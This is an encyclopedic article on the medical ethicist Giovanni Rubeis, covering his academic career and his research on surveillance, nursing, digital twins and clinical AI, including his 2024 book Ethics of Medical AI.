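# Giovanni Rubeis: career and work in the ethics of digital medicine and clinical AI

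## Career from Tübingen and Heidelberg to Krems, Greifswald and Graz

Giovanni Rubeis (born 1981 in Villach, Austria) is a philosopher and medical ethicist who works on the digitalisation of healthcare, especially artificial intelligence in medicine. He has been Professor of Health Care Ethics at the University of Graz since March 2026. According to the university's interview with him, *What is ‘Dr AI’ supposed to decide, Giovanni Rubeis?* (2026), the chair belongs to the Faculty of Catholic Theology, where he heads the Health Care Ethics unit of the Institute for Moral Theology.

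Many pages still list Rubeis in an earlier post. Science Media Center's profile for journalists, *Prof. Dr. Giovanni Rubeis*, places him in Krems, and the author's note for the German edition of his book at the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln places him in Greifswald. Universitätsmedizin Greifswald's staff page, *Mitarbeitende des Instituts für Ethik und Geschichte der Medizin*, lists him under former staff and gives Graz as his address from 1 March 2026.

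Medical ethics is the branch of applied ethics concerned with how people in healthcare and biomedical research should act, for example when to stop a treatment or how to allocate scarce organs. Medical AI, which Rubeis abbreviates as MAI, is artificial intelligence used in diagnosis, treatment, nursing, mental healthcare or the running of health services. Rubeis came to both fields from academic philosophy.

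### Philosophy in Vienna, Tübingen and Bochum

Rubeis studied philosophy at the University of Vienna from 2002 to 2005 and then spent a year in Tübingen on an Erasmus scholarship. The fullest account of his career up to 2023 is Karl Landsteiner University's *Curriculum vitae*, from his years in Krems. It dates his diploma thesis, on Schopenhauer's reading of Kant, to November 2006. Kant had held that people know things only as they appear, never as they are in themselves. Schopenhauer kept the distinction but thought that each of us has access to the thing-in-itself, because we experience ourselves from the inside as will. Rubeis questioned this step in his title ("The will as thing-in-itself?"), and his subtitle referred to the errors in Schopenhauer's interpretation. The thesis appeared as a book in 2007, with a second edition in 2009.

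Rubeis wrote his doctorate at Tübingen between February 2007 and July 2011, under the philosopher Otfried Höffe. His thesis was on the economist and liberal theorist Friedrich August Hayek. Hayek argued that "social justice" is an empty phrase when applied to market outcomes, since nobody hands them out, and that a government that tries to enforce it will end up directing people's lives. Rubeis treated this critique as the key to Hayek's entire work. He named the thesis "Der erste Schritt zur Knechtschaft" ("The first step towards serfdom") after Hayek's best-known book, and published it in Berlin in 2012.

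By then he was working at the Forum Scientiarum, an interdisciplinary institution in Tübingen. He had taken its study programme on cosmology, evolution and history in 2009–2010, which led to a co-written chapter on the theory of humour, and had stayed on as a research assistant. The sources differ on his role from 2011 to 2014. The historian Sabine Braunschweig describes him as a freelancer at the Forum in *Das wichtige Brückenfach*, a history of the Heidelberg institute he later joined. His CV lists him as project coordinator and lecturer, and it is the better guide here because it is more specific. A Fritz Thyssen Foundation grant supported him from November 2011 to October 2013 in a project on how early modern thinkers conceived of the human being. From 2014 to 2015 he taught for a year in the philosophy department at Bochum.

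### Halle and Ulm: the move into medical ethics

In 2015 Rubeis became a research associate at the Institute for History and Ethics of Medicine in Halle. As Braunschweig recounts, the German licensing regulations for doctors have required medical schools since 1970 to teach the intellectual, historical and ethical foundations of a doctor's conduct, which makes a Hayek scholar's move to a medical faculty less surprising. The director in Halle was Florian Steger, who had studied medicine, classical philology and history. According to Ulm University's *Steger, Florian, Univ.-Prof. Dr*, Steger moved to the corresponding institute in Ulm on 1 July 2016. Rubeis joined the Ulm institute in the same year and stayed until 2019.

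Karl Landsteiner University's *Full list of publications* has thirteen journal articles by Rubeis for 2017 to 2019, all co-authored with Steger. They deal mainly with reproductive medicine: egg freezing, mitochondrial transfer, and "saviour siblings", children whose tissue can help a sick brother or sister. Others cover subjects such as methadone as a cancer drug and the use of live animals in medical training.

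*A burden from birth* (2018), which Rubeis wrote with Steger, examines non-invasive prenatal testing, which looks for genetic conditions in the fetus using a sample of the mother's blood. Critics hold that the tests send a hostile message to people with disabilities. Rubeis and Steger traced the problem to what they called the burden assumption, the belief that a child with a disability is necessarily a burden to parents and family. They argued that this belief rests mostly on misinformation and a false model of disability, and cited empirical studies and parents' accounts showing that raising such a child need not lower the quality of life. They proposed better genetic counselling that presents research findings alongside first-person accounts and leaves the decision to the pregnant woman. Their argument offers little answer to people who object to the screening itself rather than to the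 beliefs people bring to it.

In *Risks and benefits of human germline genome editing* (2018), the same authors weighed changes to the DNA of embryos or reproductive cells, which later generations would inherit. They thought further research might soon bring the medical risk to individuals below the benefit. They considered the social risk, a feared slide from preventing disease to enhancing healthy people, manageable if lawmakers set the rules before clinics start. But they thought the risk to the population might be too high, because nobody can model well how edited genes would affect the gene pool.

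Rubeis's first listed paper on digital health is *Patient Autonomy and Quality of Care in Telehealthcare* (2018), written with Maximilian Schochow and Steger. Telehealthcare lets professionals treat patients at a distance and lets patients track their own condition with devices. Supporters thought it would give patients more control, while opponents feared that it would make medicine impersonal and turn daily life into a medical matter. Rubeis and his co-authors examined reviews, randomised trials and narrative ethical analyses. They concluded that remote care can strengthen a patient's autonomy when it is accompanied by a personal relationship of trust and support, and can improve care when professionals fit it to the person's needs.

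*Giovanni Rubeis, Medical Ethicist and Philosopher*, a Karl Landsteiner University portrait from about 2023, says he began working on digitalisation seven years earlier, so around 2016. His publications suggest that it became his main subject in 2019 and 2020, as he moved to Heidelberg. Two of the thirteen articles listed from 2017 to 2019 deal with digital health, compared with eight of the thirteen from 2020. The earliest talk on the subject in the same list, about the promise and risks of mobile health apps, is from September 2018.

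### Heidelberg, 2019–2021

Rubeis worked at the Institute for History and Ethics of Medicine at Heidelberg's medical faculty from April 2019 to July 2021, according to his RelBib library record, *Rubeis, Giovanni 1981-*. The institute started in 1961 as an institute for the history of medicine and added ethics to its name in 2009. He came as a research associate for NOVELLE, a project on emergencies in nursing homes during the last phase of residents' lives. The Joint Federal Committee of the German health system funded the project. Its papers discuss, for example, whether staff should attempt resuscitation when they find a resident lifeless, and what part relatives play in an emergency. Technology was not its main focus.

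At the same time, he built up a second line of work with the philosopher Nadia Primc. Braunschweig credits the pair with establishing the institute's research focus on digitalisation and AI in medicine and nursing, and with a curriculum on the ethics of digital medicine for Heidelberg's medical students.

Rubeis and Primc also led a project on AI-based assistance for older adults, funded by the state of Baden-Württemberg, from June 2020 to May 2022. Heidelberg University's *Entwicklung ethischer Anforderungen an KI-basierte Assistenzsysteme im Alter* describes "ambient assisted living" systems, which support older people in everyday tasks so that they can stay in their own homes for longer. The newest systems use sensors and AI to collect data in real time and build standardised profiles of activity. If a person's vital signs or behaviour depart from the standard, the system alerts a carer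 or relative, who may step in. A system meant to keep someone independent therefore watches them closely at home, and it may push them to conform to the standard profile. The project aimed to analyse this tension between independence, privacy and surveillance, and to use the results in the design of the technology.

The second project he led, on digital tools in nursing, ran from March 2020 to February 2021 on a grant from the Volkswagen Foundation. Its main event was an international symposium in September 2020, which Heidelberg University's *Digitalisierung der Pflege* (2021) mentions when announcing a lecture series on the same theme. Rubeis, Primc and Kris Vera Hartmann, who had worked on the assistance project, edited the conference volume. When it appeared, Karl Landsteiner University (2022) described it as the first German-language discussion of the ethics of digital care from several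 disciplinary perspectives.

In these years Rubeis also completed his habilitation, the post-doctoral qualification that gives the right to teach independently at a university in German-speaking countries. Candidates can submit one large monograph or, in the cumulative form, a set of published papers. Rubeis submitted a cumulative habilitation titled "Ethik der Digitalisierung der Gesundheitsversorgung" ("Ethics of Digitalization in Healthcare"). His CV from Karl Landsteiner University gives its dates as "4/2019–12/2011", but 2011 is a slip for 2021, since the same CV lists 17 December 2021 as the day he received the right to teach, and Braunschweig also gives December 2021 as the completion date. In Braunschweig's list of habilitations at the institute since 1965, his is the twelfth.

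### Krems, 2021–2025

Karl Landsteiner University of Health Sciences, a private university in Krems on the Danube, had already appointed him Professor of Biomedical and Public Health Ethics in August 2021 and given him the task of building a new division of that name.

Rubeis staffed the division with people from philosophy, ethics, the social sciences, medicine, public health and nursing. He explained this mix by citing the complexity of the subject and the need to consider ethics while a technology is still being developed. According to Karl Landsteiner University's *Division Biomedical and Public Health Ethics*, the division's programme combined the digital transformation of healthcare with a public health perspective. This meant paying attention to social determinants, the circumstances outside the clinic that shape people's health and access to care.

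The university called the division unique in Austria. Its portrait of Rubeis bases this claim on the division's emphasis on digitalisation and its range of disciplines, while acknowledging two other Austrian professorships with a focus on medical ethics. This is a fair description of the division's main work, but the subject was also being studied elsewhere in Austria. In January 2023, the University of Graz's *Medizin-Ethik ist per se interdisziplinär* (2023) listed the digitalisation of nursing among the current research fields of Martina Schmidhuber, who then held the Graz chair that Rubeis holds now.

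While at Krems, Rubeis was co-principal investigator on two larger projects. One, funded by the German federal government, studied how hospitals can manage with "lean" medical data, meaning the right data at the right time. The other, a European project running until August 2027, is developing smartphone-assisted group psychotherapy for adolescents. He also wrote the book *Ethics of Medical AI* (2024) at Krems.

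Outside research, Rubeis sat on the ethics committees of his own university and of the University for Continuing Education in Krems, and on a committee for equal opportunities. Karl Landsteiner University's *Univ.-Prof. Dr. Giovanni Rubeis* also lists him as a member of the commission for scientific integrity and as co-founder of the working group on digitalisation and health in the Academy for Ethics in Medicine, a German learned society. He trained physicians in ethics for the Austrian Medical Chamber and psychotherapists for their German federal chamber. From 2021, he taught in workshops on AI ethics with the Austrian Parliament.

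The sources also disagree about his position at Simon Fraser University in Vancouver in 2021. His CV lists him as a guest lecturer, while Greifswald later described him as a visiting professor there. The CV is the better source here because it distinguishes between the two titles, using "visiting professor" only for his return to the Heidelberg medical faculty in 2022.

### Greifswald and Graz

On 1 April 2025 Rubeis became director of the Institute for Ethics and History of Medicine at the university hospital in Greifswald, in the German state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. The state parliament had made it easier to use patient data for research in summer 2024. In Universitätsmedizin Greifswald's press release on his appointment, *Künstliche Intelligenz optimal für Patienten nutzen* (2025), Rubeis said he was drawn there as a researcher because the state was a national pioneer in the simple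 and secure use of anonymised data, and he saw a "unique opportunity" to contribute to personalised medicine. According to the release, he had for years examined which data medicine may use and when it would be less responsible to leave them unused.

Rubeis stayed in Greifswald for eleven months. The Greifswald staff page gives the date of his move to Graz but no reason. The institute now has an acting head.

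The University of Graz created the chair in 2019 at its Institute for Moral Theology. Schmidhuber, whom the university describes as Austria's first professor of health care ethics, built it up. Moral theology is the part of Catholic theology that deals with how people should act, and according to the university, the institute has long emphasized medical ethics and bioethics. Schmidhuber's research covered dementia and ageing, human rights in medicine, reproductive medicine and rare diseases, according to an earlier university page.

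Under Rubeis the unit still studies the ethics of medicine for older people, and it lists AI in medicine and nursing first among its research topics, followed by mobile health technologies, mental health and public health. The University of Graz says all this research is based on critical medical ethics, an approach Rubeis developed. The unit teaches in the master's programme in applied ethics, helps train ethics teachers for schools, and contributes courses at the Medical University of Graz.

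## Research on data, surveillance and care in digital health

Rubeis developed many of his ideas on digital health in journal articles published between 2020 and 2025. Several of these articles are about nursing, where sensors, robots and software can take over tasks that used to require a nurse at the bedside.

### Nurses as "guardians of humanity"

In *Guardians of humanity?* (2020), Rubeis asked what place remains for nurses when robots or AI systems could do many of their tasks. He found that earlier debates had cast nurses as guardians who defend patients against dehumanising technology, a role he considers outdated. Later writers carried this role into the digital age and expected nurses to reduce the harmful effects of any new technology on the ward.

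He lists its false assumptions in the slides for a later talk, *Einsatz von KI* ("The use of AI"). One is that humans and technology are opposites. To counter this, his article draws on new materialism, a group of theories in which a technology has no fixed essence and acquires its meaning in use. A tablet at the bedside can draw the nurse's eyes away from the patient or give them both something to look at together. The slides open with the physician John Forbes, who in 1821 praised the stethoscope, then a new instrument, but doubted that it would ever come into general use because it took time and went against all the habits of his profession.

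Rubeis also objects to reducing nursing to care in the narrow sense of comfort and emotional support. Nurses also assess, document and coordinate, and people who overlook this work will see little reason to consult them about software. Finally, the guardian role presupposes that others develop AI and introduce it from above, while nurses limit the harm. Rubeis wants nurses to help develop the technology, decide on its use and implement it. He expects this to raise their standing in the health system and make care more person-centred.

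People who are much more optimistic about technology make the same demand. *The cooperation between nurses and a new digital colleague* presents AI-driven monitoring of older people's daily lives as a complement to nurses, and calls for nurses to be involved in every stage of its design and use. Wynn goes further in *The digital dilemma in nursing*, suggesting that nursing's idea of care may no longer match what patients need. Robot carers could offer dignity and make people feel less of a burden. Someone who is ashamed to need help with washing might well prefer a machine. But some hospital patients interviewed for *Expectations of new technologies in nursing care among hospital patients in Germany* feared that technology would reduce them to numbers and cause them to lose contact with nurses.

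Patients evidently differ, and nurses on a design team cannot decide for them. Rubeis's alternative also requires power that nurses may not have. If a nurse can only adjust the alarm settings on a system the employer has already bought, the nurse is still cushioning its effects.

### Digital positivism and the nursing gaze

Rubeis's *Adiaphorisation and the digital nursing gaze* (2022) examines how nurses look at patients. Writers on nursing have credited nurses with a stereoscopic vision that sees the patient as a subject and a body at the same time. Some commentators think the growing use of technology and measurable data is shifting attention towards the body alone.

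Karl Landsteiner University's *Digital Myopia of Nursing and Geriatric Care* summarises how Rubeis develops this worry. Algorithms increasingly assess pain, predict the course of an illness and recommend treatment. They work with a "data double", a digital representation of the person made up only of technical values. Rubeis says the nursing gaze "becomes blind in one eye" as staff rely more on this double and their decisions increasingly follow standard assumptions, which cannot be the best for everyone.

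Rubeis criticises digital positivism, the belief that data show a patient's condition neutrally and completely. He gave a talk on it in Aachen in January 2023, according to Karl Landsteiner University's list of his lectures. Data are not neutral, because somebody decided what to measure and which values count as normal. They are also incomplete, because sensors don't register things like a patient's wish to be left alone.

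A supporter of continuous monitoring can accept all this. A mattress sensor is useful if it gives staff more information than they had before, and at night they may otherwise have none. The criticism therefore applies to staff and managers who treat the readings as a complete picture of the patient, but it is not a reason to stop measuring.

### Liquid health and surveillance capitalism

Two of Rubeis's main terms come from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who described modernity as a process in which fixed norms, roles and relationships become liquid. "Liquid surveillance", a term Bauman developed with the sociologist David Lyon, is surveillance that spreads through everyday devices, which people often carry willingly, and no longer needs a fixed place such as a prison or factory. "Adiaphorisation" is Bauman's word for the process by which people stop judging an action in moral terms.

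According to Rubeis, supporters of monitoring in long-term care present it as a way to a better life with fewer limitations. Carers may then stop asking whether it achieves this, or whether the resident wants to live under such control.

In *Liquid Health. Medicine in the age of surveillance capitalism* (2023), he added the economics of surveillance capitalism, the economist Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model that turns human behaviour into a raw material. According to *Surveillance-capitalist biopolitics*, people produce data whenever they use a digital service, and companies collect the surplus and use algorithms to predict what those people will do. They can sell these predictions, above all to advertisers. In Zuboff's view, the final aim is to steer and even change behaviour.

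Rubeis argues that most ethical debate focuses on the devices and ignores the business model behind them. He proposes the concept of "liquid health" to examine both together. He argues that digital devices change what counts as health and illness, extend the reach of medicine, and make the roles of those involved less fixed. A sleep tracker, for example, turns an ordinary bad night into a health matter. Its owner becomes a patient without seeing a doctor, and a company becomes involved in their health.

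Rubeis accepts that such devices can personalise treatment and give users more control, but he hypothesises that surveillance capitalism may undermine both. A company that makes money from data benefits when people use the device more, whether or not their health improves.

This argument is persuasive for consumer apps and wearables. It applies less well to a public hospital that monitors its own patients, keeps the readings on its own servers and sells nothing. Such a hospital could still reduce patients to their data doubles, so the two criticisms need separate evidence. Rubeis offers a way of looking at digital health, but it cannot be used to determine how often commercial interests compromise treatment.

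Montori, by contrast, argues in *The Un-Mattering of People* that healthcare had already become industrialised, which made it receptive to companies that trade in data. *The Increasing Influence of Big Tech in Health and Medicine* instead uses the idea of "sphere transgressions", in which a company carries its power from one area of life into another. This idea also covers a technology company that gains influence over how medicine works without ever selling health data.

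### Example: sensors in an older person's home

Suppose an 84-year-old widow lives alone with the kinds of sensors Rubeis discusses. Sensors in her clothing record physiological data, and sensors in the floor register how she walks and whether she falls. A smart mattress tracks her sleep, and a door sensor raises an alert when she goes out. Software compares the readings with a desired pattern. One week it detects that she gets up at 3 a.m. every night and spends forty minutes in the kitchen, and it notifies her daughter.

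The readings are accurate, but nobody could tell from them whether the widow is in pain, misses her husband or enjoys a night-time radio programme. A nurse who knew her could ask. The widow benefits if the system brings help after a fall, and her daughter gains some peace of mind. The care service may make fewer visits and, depending on the contract, the manufacturer may gain data. After the third worried phone call, the widow may decide to lie awake in bed until six, which would improve her profile but make her nights worse. The Heidelberg project on assisted living had raised this problem of pressure to conform.

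There is still a strong case for monitoring her, because without sensors she might lie on the floor for hours. Human checks intrude too, since a carer who opens the bedroom door at night can wake a resident. Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson (2023), in *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes*, point out that cameras can replace such visits and keep residents safe without disturbing their sleep. Rönning, Svanholm and colleagues (2026), in *To Have One Extra Eye*, interviewed 28 professionals at a nursing home with digital supervision. The professionals described the system as an extra eye that affected patient safety and the way they worked, but also spoke of stress and technical problems.

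Other staff describe what they miss when they don't enter the room. In *Exploring resistance to implementation of welfare technology in municipal healthcare services*, a care worker explained that on entering a room she noticed smells and how things were overall, and the patient might mention wanting to watch television a bit longer. A participant in *The Ethical, Care, and Client-Caregiver Relationship Impacts* approved of leaving clients undisturbed at night, but noted that for many people the home care visit is the only one all day. Another said that carers were monitored too. Signing a medication list late now triggered a report, and a carer with too many reports could lose the authority to do the task.

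Monitoring is thus easiest to justify when it replaces a check that nobody wants, and hardest when it replaces company. Rubeis's warning about dehumanised care is convincing in the second case, but he has not shown that monitoring must lead to it. The nurses interviewed for *How nursing informatization impacts nurses’ humanistic caring* felt a tension between standardised digital work and humane care, but their accounts suggest that they were adapting their care rather than giving it up. All these studies rely on interviews or focus groups, mostly with staff, so they cannot show whether monitored residents fall less often or feel lonelier.

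### Digital twins as "hyperreal patients"

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular object, kept up to date with data from that object. In medicine, it models a patient or an organ, and doctors could try out a treatment on it first. Rubeis discussed digital twins in a 2022 book chapter, "Hyperreal Patients". In the subtitle, he calls them "simulacra" and refers to their impact on clinical heuristics, the working rules clinicians use to reach a judgement.

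Rubeis takes the terms "simulacrum" and "hyperreality" from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard. A simulacrum is a copy that no longer depends on an original, and in hyperreality people take such copies to be more real than the things themselves. Rubeis argues that a digital twin can displace the patient it models. In practice, this would happen if the twin predicted that a drug was working, the patient reported feeling worse, and her doctor dismissed her report because it did not fit the model.

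Continuous monitoring is also the best answer to this worry, because new data can correct the model every day. Doctors without a twin also rely on a model of the patient, which they formed in a short appointment and may not revise for months. But more measurements help only with what the sensors can measure. A twin that receives only sensor data cannot reflect that the patient feels worse. Whether it displaces her therefore depends on whether her doctors accept her own account as evidence against it.

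### What people mean by "democratizing" medical AI

Supporters of digital medicine often promise to "democratize" healthcare. The American cardiologist Eric Topol, for instance, expects AI to free doctors from mechanical tasks and give them more time for patients. He also expects patients who own their data to meet doctors as equals. Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler (2022) examined what writers mean by "democratize" in *"Democratizing" artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare*.

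Their search for English-language articles produced 2,071 hits. They removed duplicates and articles that mentioned the term only in passing, then added documents from professional societies and international organisations, for a total of 35 texts. For each text, they asked what its authors wanted to make more democratic, who the "demos" or people was, and which theory of democracy the proposal was based on. They derived categories from a small random sample and checked them against the remaining texts, which gave them four visions.

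In "AI for the people", AI itself makes healthcare more democratic by empowering patients or widening access. One example is a tool that analyses children's faces for signs of genetic syndromes, so that doctors in areas without specialists know which children to refer.

"AI by the people" means enabling doctors and researchers without programming skills to build and use AI. One team proposed a virtual reality platform where users train a model by grabbing and sorting images. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have key roles in this vision.

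"People in AI" is about the data used to train algorithms. Developers often use data from one institution, which can bias an algorithm against patients elsewhere. Proposed remedies include open data sets and federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own data.

In the remaining vision, AI is under democratic control. Citizens and patients help design it, or elected governments regulate it through enforceable law.

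Rubeis and colleagues found in all four visions "technical solutionism", the belief that technology can fix problems that are really social or political. It was weakest in the call for democratic rule. They were most critical of the idea of the patient as a consumer who owns data. They argued that this idea reduces democracy to freedom from interference by doctors and overlooks the gap between people who supply data and companies that have the means to process it, which open access alone will not close. They called instead for rights to fair distribution, and for procedures that give everyone affected a say in how AI is developed and used.

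Their map is useful because it separates four different demands that are described with the same word. Their conclusion that most of the visions focus mainly on patients as consumers goes somewhat beyond the map, since in their own analysis this figure appears chiefly in "AI for the people". In the other visions, the people are professionals, contributors of data or citizens. The team also did not count how often each vision occurs, and it acknowledged that English-language publications favour comparatively privileged voices.

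The democratic argument for self-monitoring is strongest in places with few doctors. Someone who lives far from a clinic can benefit from a phone that detects a problem, even if they have no say in how the software works. Access to care and control by citizens are separate benefits, and a technology can provide just one of them.

### Heart-disease apps in India

*Exploring Heart Disease–Related mHealth Apps in India* (Dubbala, Prizak and colleagues, 2025), which Rubeis co-authored, focuses on access. Heart disease is the leading cause of death in India. Health apps could help people whom other services do not reach, but only if those people can find and understand them.

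Searching an app store by hand mainly brings up popular apps, so the team automated the search. They started from public lists of more than 2.3 million Google apps and 1.2 million Apple apps and selected those in the medical and fitness categories. For each one, their program retrieved the current store entry, then looked up similar apps and others by the same developer, repeating this until no new apps appeared. They found 108,945 apps in Google's store in December 2022 and 118,555 in Apple's in July 2023.

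Very few apps catered for speakers of Indian languages. About 1.7% of the Apple apps supported at least one Indian language, and 0.5% of the Google apps had a description in one. These figures measure different things because Google's store did not list the languages an app supports. The few Google apps in Indian languages had more installs and better ratings on average. Dubbala and colleagues see this as a strong case for developing more of them, although such a small group of apps may do well for reasons other than language.

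The team then searched the English descriptions for terms related to heart disease and found 1,681 apps on Apple's store and 588 on Google's. About 90% were free, but more than 70% had no ratings or reviews, which suggests that few people use them. An algorithm that groups texts by vocabulary sorted the apps into three clusters: clinical, fitness and lifestyle, and sleep and wellness. Only about half were clinical. Many of the others are probably workout, diet or meditation apps that mention the heart, so the number of dedicated heart-disease apps is even smaller than these totals.

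The totals may also be too low. Of the 80,319 apps on Google's store with English descriptions, only 40,648 remained after the team removed apps on animal health. It's unlikely that half of the apps were for animals, so the filter may also have removed some for people.

The study gives a good picture of what the stores offered, and its public code allows others to repeat the search. The team did not assess the apps' medical quality, so the study cannot show whether any of them work. Install counts also do not show how many people still use an app. A shortage of apps does not necessarily mean a shortage of care, since one good app that reaches millions of people could do more than many unused ones.

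### An ethics roadmap for digital mental healthcare

Rubeis's call to address ethics during development met practical limits in ASP*belong*, the EU-funded project for adolescents that he helped lead from Krems. Its first product is Lina, an augmented-reality smartphone game that adds virtual elements to the camera's view. School classes play it together in six weekly sessions that aim to strengthen their sense of belonging. In *Integrating ethics in digital mental healthcare technologies*, Spahl and Rubeis (2025) describe how they worked on the ethics of the game when its basic design already existed in an earlier prototype.

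They call their method PERA, the "Principle-based Empirically Grounded Roadmap Approach". They first surveyed the principles that ethicists have proposed for similar technologies, then analysed 38 articles to see how developers of comparable games dealt with ethical questions. Next, they studied Lina's development through interviews, project documents, observation of meetings, and workshops. In the interviews they asked about difficult decisions rather than about "ethics", because developers tended to equate ethics with committee approval. One developer preferred not to be interviewed, saying that a colleague was responsible for the ethics application.

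To combine the results, Spahl and Rubeis revised principles and practice in light of each other. Accessibility, for example, came to include placing the game's physical markers where wheelchair users can reach them. Practice also led them to include "social connection" in the roadmap, a principle that only one of the ethics papers in their survey had discussed. Lina tells players to find a classmate whose phone shows a particular symbol. An ethicist might criticise this instruction as a limit on players' autonomy, but it brings young people together.

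The outcome is a roadmap for an interactive website, with examples and no ranking of principles. Developers of later versions can adapt it without an ethicist on the team.

Young people had a considerable say in Lina. A London youth theatre held weekly workshops with 12- to 14-year-olds for seven months, and ten adolescent co-researchers advised the project. This comes close to the participation Rubeis had demanded for nurses. The ethicists had less influence on the basic design, and they knew that not all of their suggestions could go into it.

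The paper shows that such a method is feasible and that some developers found the discussions valuable. It provides no evidence yet that the roadmap leads to better games, and a trial of Lina's effectiveness in three countries was still to come. Spahl and Rubeis also concede that they largely adopted the project's existing idea of good care and did not fully address the economic setting of such products, which "Liquid Health" had treated as indispensable. They planned to stay involved in the next versions, partly to see how well the roadmap works.

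## The book Ethics of Medical AI and his public views on clinical AI

Rubeis brought much of this work together in *Ethics of Medical AI* (2024), a 257-page book for health professionals, policymakers, researchers and students. Its publisher, Springer, advertises it as the "first book to provide a coherent overview" of the ethics of AI in medicine.

Rubeis divides the book into two parts. In "Foundations" he looks for a definition of AI, recounts the history of medical AI and introduces medical and data ethics. In "Ethical Analysis" he devotes a chapter each to practices, relationships and environments, and closes with a chapter of lessons. He argues that AI changes healthcare at all three levels. According to Karl Landsteiner University's *Pioneering Book Explores the Ethics of Medical AI*, he departs from conventional medical ethics by considering the social context of the people behind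 the data. He also considers power asymmetries, which are lasting differences between social groups in their ability to shape decisions, institutions and access to care.

In evidence-based medicine, the leading approach today, doctors choose treatments based on empirical studies. Rubeis pointed out in an interview about the book (AITEC Podcast's *Giovanni Rubeis*) that these studies show what helps the average patient, who is a statistical fiction, while doctors treat real people. AI could narrow this gap by using far more data about the individual. But Ephraim (2026), in *Review of Ethics of Medical AI*, notes that Rubeis also repeats his warning against reducing patients to their data.

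One of the failures he discussed in the podcast was Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. Around 2016 and 2017, researchers ran it on past cases, and it took seconds to produce recommendations that matched those of hospital tumour boards in about 98% of them, as he recalled. It then failed to handle the complexity of real cases. Korean hospitals struggled to adapt it because its developers had built it around American medicine, including its terminology. It also needed standardised data and could not process doctors' notes. The early results were weak evidence, since agreement with a tumour board doesn't show that patients do better.

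Gaulin reports in *Harvard Researchers Warn Contextual Errors May Limit Medical AI Across Clinical Settings* that medical AI can now summarise clinical notes, so part of this obstacle is gone. However, the researchers Gaulin covers warn that such systems may still perform inconsistently across clinical settings, a problem Watson had in Korea.

### Practices, relationships and environments

Practices are what clinicians do, including how they come to know a patient. Until now, doctors have picked out the relevant laboratory results and other findings and combined them with what they know about the patient's life. Rubeis calls this "reading the patient". A doctor who knows that a patient has no family support, for instance, may rule out a treatment that would otherwise seem suitable. With AI, the doctor first encounters a model built from the patient's data, using variables that other people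 have already chosen. Rubeis calls this new way of working "smart data practices".

The change is real, though perhaps more gradual than he suggests, because laboratory forms and treatment guidelines also select what a doctor sees. He also does not want doctors to rely on conversation alone. When the podcast's hosts asked about patients who misremember their symptoms, he said sensors were much more reliable than self-reports, provided developers measure the right things and remove bias.

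AI changes the relationship between doctor and patient by adding an artificial agent to it. Rubeis thinks many AI applications are more than passive tools because they act and make decisions. A patient may therefore have to trust a recommendation that did not come from the doctor, and it is unclear who is responsible if it is wrong.

Environments are the places where people work, live and receive care. When a patient with a chronic illness uses a monitoring device at home, medicine enters the home. Rubeis writes, in a passage quoted in Chelsea Ma's *Ethics of Care in the Era of Algorithms* (2025), that this may change the home's "moral geography", by which he means the social practices and relationships that make it up.

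On the podcast, Rubeis also discussed a more far-reaching proposal, the "guardian angel", which would give everyone a digital twin from birth. Doctors would have baseline data for anyone who later fell ill, whereas a blood test at the surgery gives only a snapshot. Rubeis sees the medical benefit but doubts that it justifies the loss of privacy. He argues that patients have the right to refuse even life-saving treatment, and asks what would be left of that autonomy if monitoring became compulsory. A health system could also use the data to impose whatever way of life costs it least.

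### Roles for clinicians, patients and AI

In the slides for his talk on AI in nursing, Rubeis distinguishes three possible roles each for the clinician, the patient and the AI. He combines some of these roles into two arrangements, one he considers desirable and one he does not.

| | Desirable arrangement | Undesirable arrangement | In neither arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Enhanced practitioner: uses AI to support best practice and concentrates on the patient | Supervisor: watches over automated processes and talks to patients when necessary | Mediator: communicates between AI and patient, with a loss of autonomy |
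| Patient | Empowered patient: gains autonomy and confidence in their own ability to act | Emancipated customer: leaves the role of patient behind | Data double: a data model represents the person |
| AI | Enabler: supports decisions and takes over time-consuming tasks | Substitute: replaces clinicians | Mediator: carries data and messages between clinician and patient |

Rubeis favours the desirable arrangement because the AI supports good practice while clinician and patient can adapt care to the individual. In the undesirable one, the institution gives up the caring relationship to make its processes more efficient. He associates the supervisor with a loss of autonomy, the substitute with dehumanisation and the emancipated customer with vulnerability. Presumably he means that customers bear the risk of a bad choice themselves, and that a seller does not have a doctor's duties towards a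 patient.

Mediation deserves a better place in this scheme. The Council of Europe's *Potential impact of ai on the doctor-patient relationship* treats the doctor as a possible mediator who helps patients give informed consent to care that involves AI. Igoumenidis and Velonaki (2026), in *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship*, describe a poorer version, in which an algorithm uses stored records to identify people at risk and a physician merely informs them and discusses their options. The physician explains an algorithm's result in both cases, but their autonomy depends on whether they can also question it.

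### Example: one eye scan in two arrangements

Suppose a 58-year-old bus driver has diabetes, which can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. A program grades photographs of his eyes for signs of this damage.

At an eye clinic, the program marks a suspicious spot on a patient's photograph, and the ophthalmologist examines the photograph herself. She also asks the patient how he manages his diabetes, and learns that he skips insulin before early shifts because he is afraid of low blood sugar while driving. He trusts the result because he trusts her. She can tell him that a program was involved, how often it makes mistakes and what other examinations are possible. If the program is a "black box", whose results nobody can fully explain, she can still give him her own reasons. She signs the report, so he knows whom to ask if it turns out to be wrong.

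In another case, the same program runs in a booth at a pharmacy, where it issues the result and books any treatment. A doctor in another city oversees hundreds of results a day and opens only those the program flags as uncertain. The driver has to trust a company he knows nothing about, and he consents by ticking a box, with nobody there to answer questions. If the program misses the damage, the doctor will not have seen the photograph, the pharmacy only rents out the space, and the manufacturer can point to the doctor's supervision.

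The booth may still be the better option if the clinic has an eight-month waiting list. Its operator could fix some of the defects by accepting liability in advance and providing a doctor by phone, but nobody would find out about the insulin unless someone asked.

In the clinic, if the ophthalmologist has thirty seconds per photograph and approves whatever the program suggests, she supervises it in name only. Igoumenidis and Velonaki expect that the diagnosing physician's role may shrink to validating an algorithm's results. They also report that physicians who are reluctant to follow AI recommendations generally make worse diagnoses. Giving doctors the final say, as Rubeis wants, can therefore make diagnoses less accurate even if it makes care more personal.

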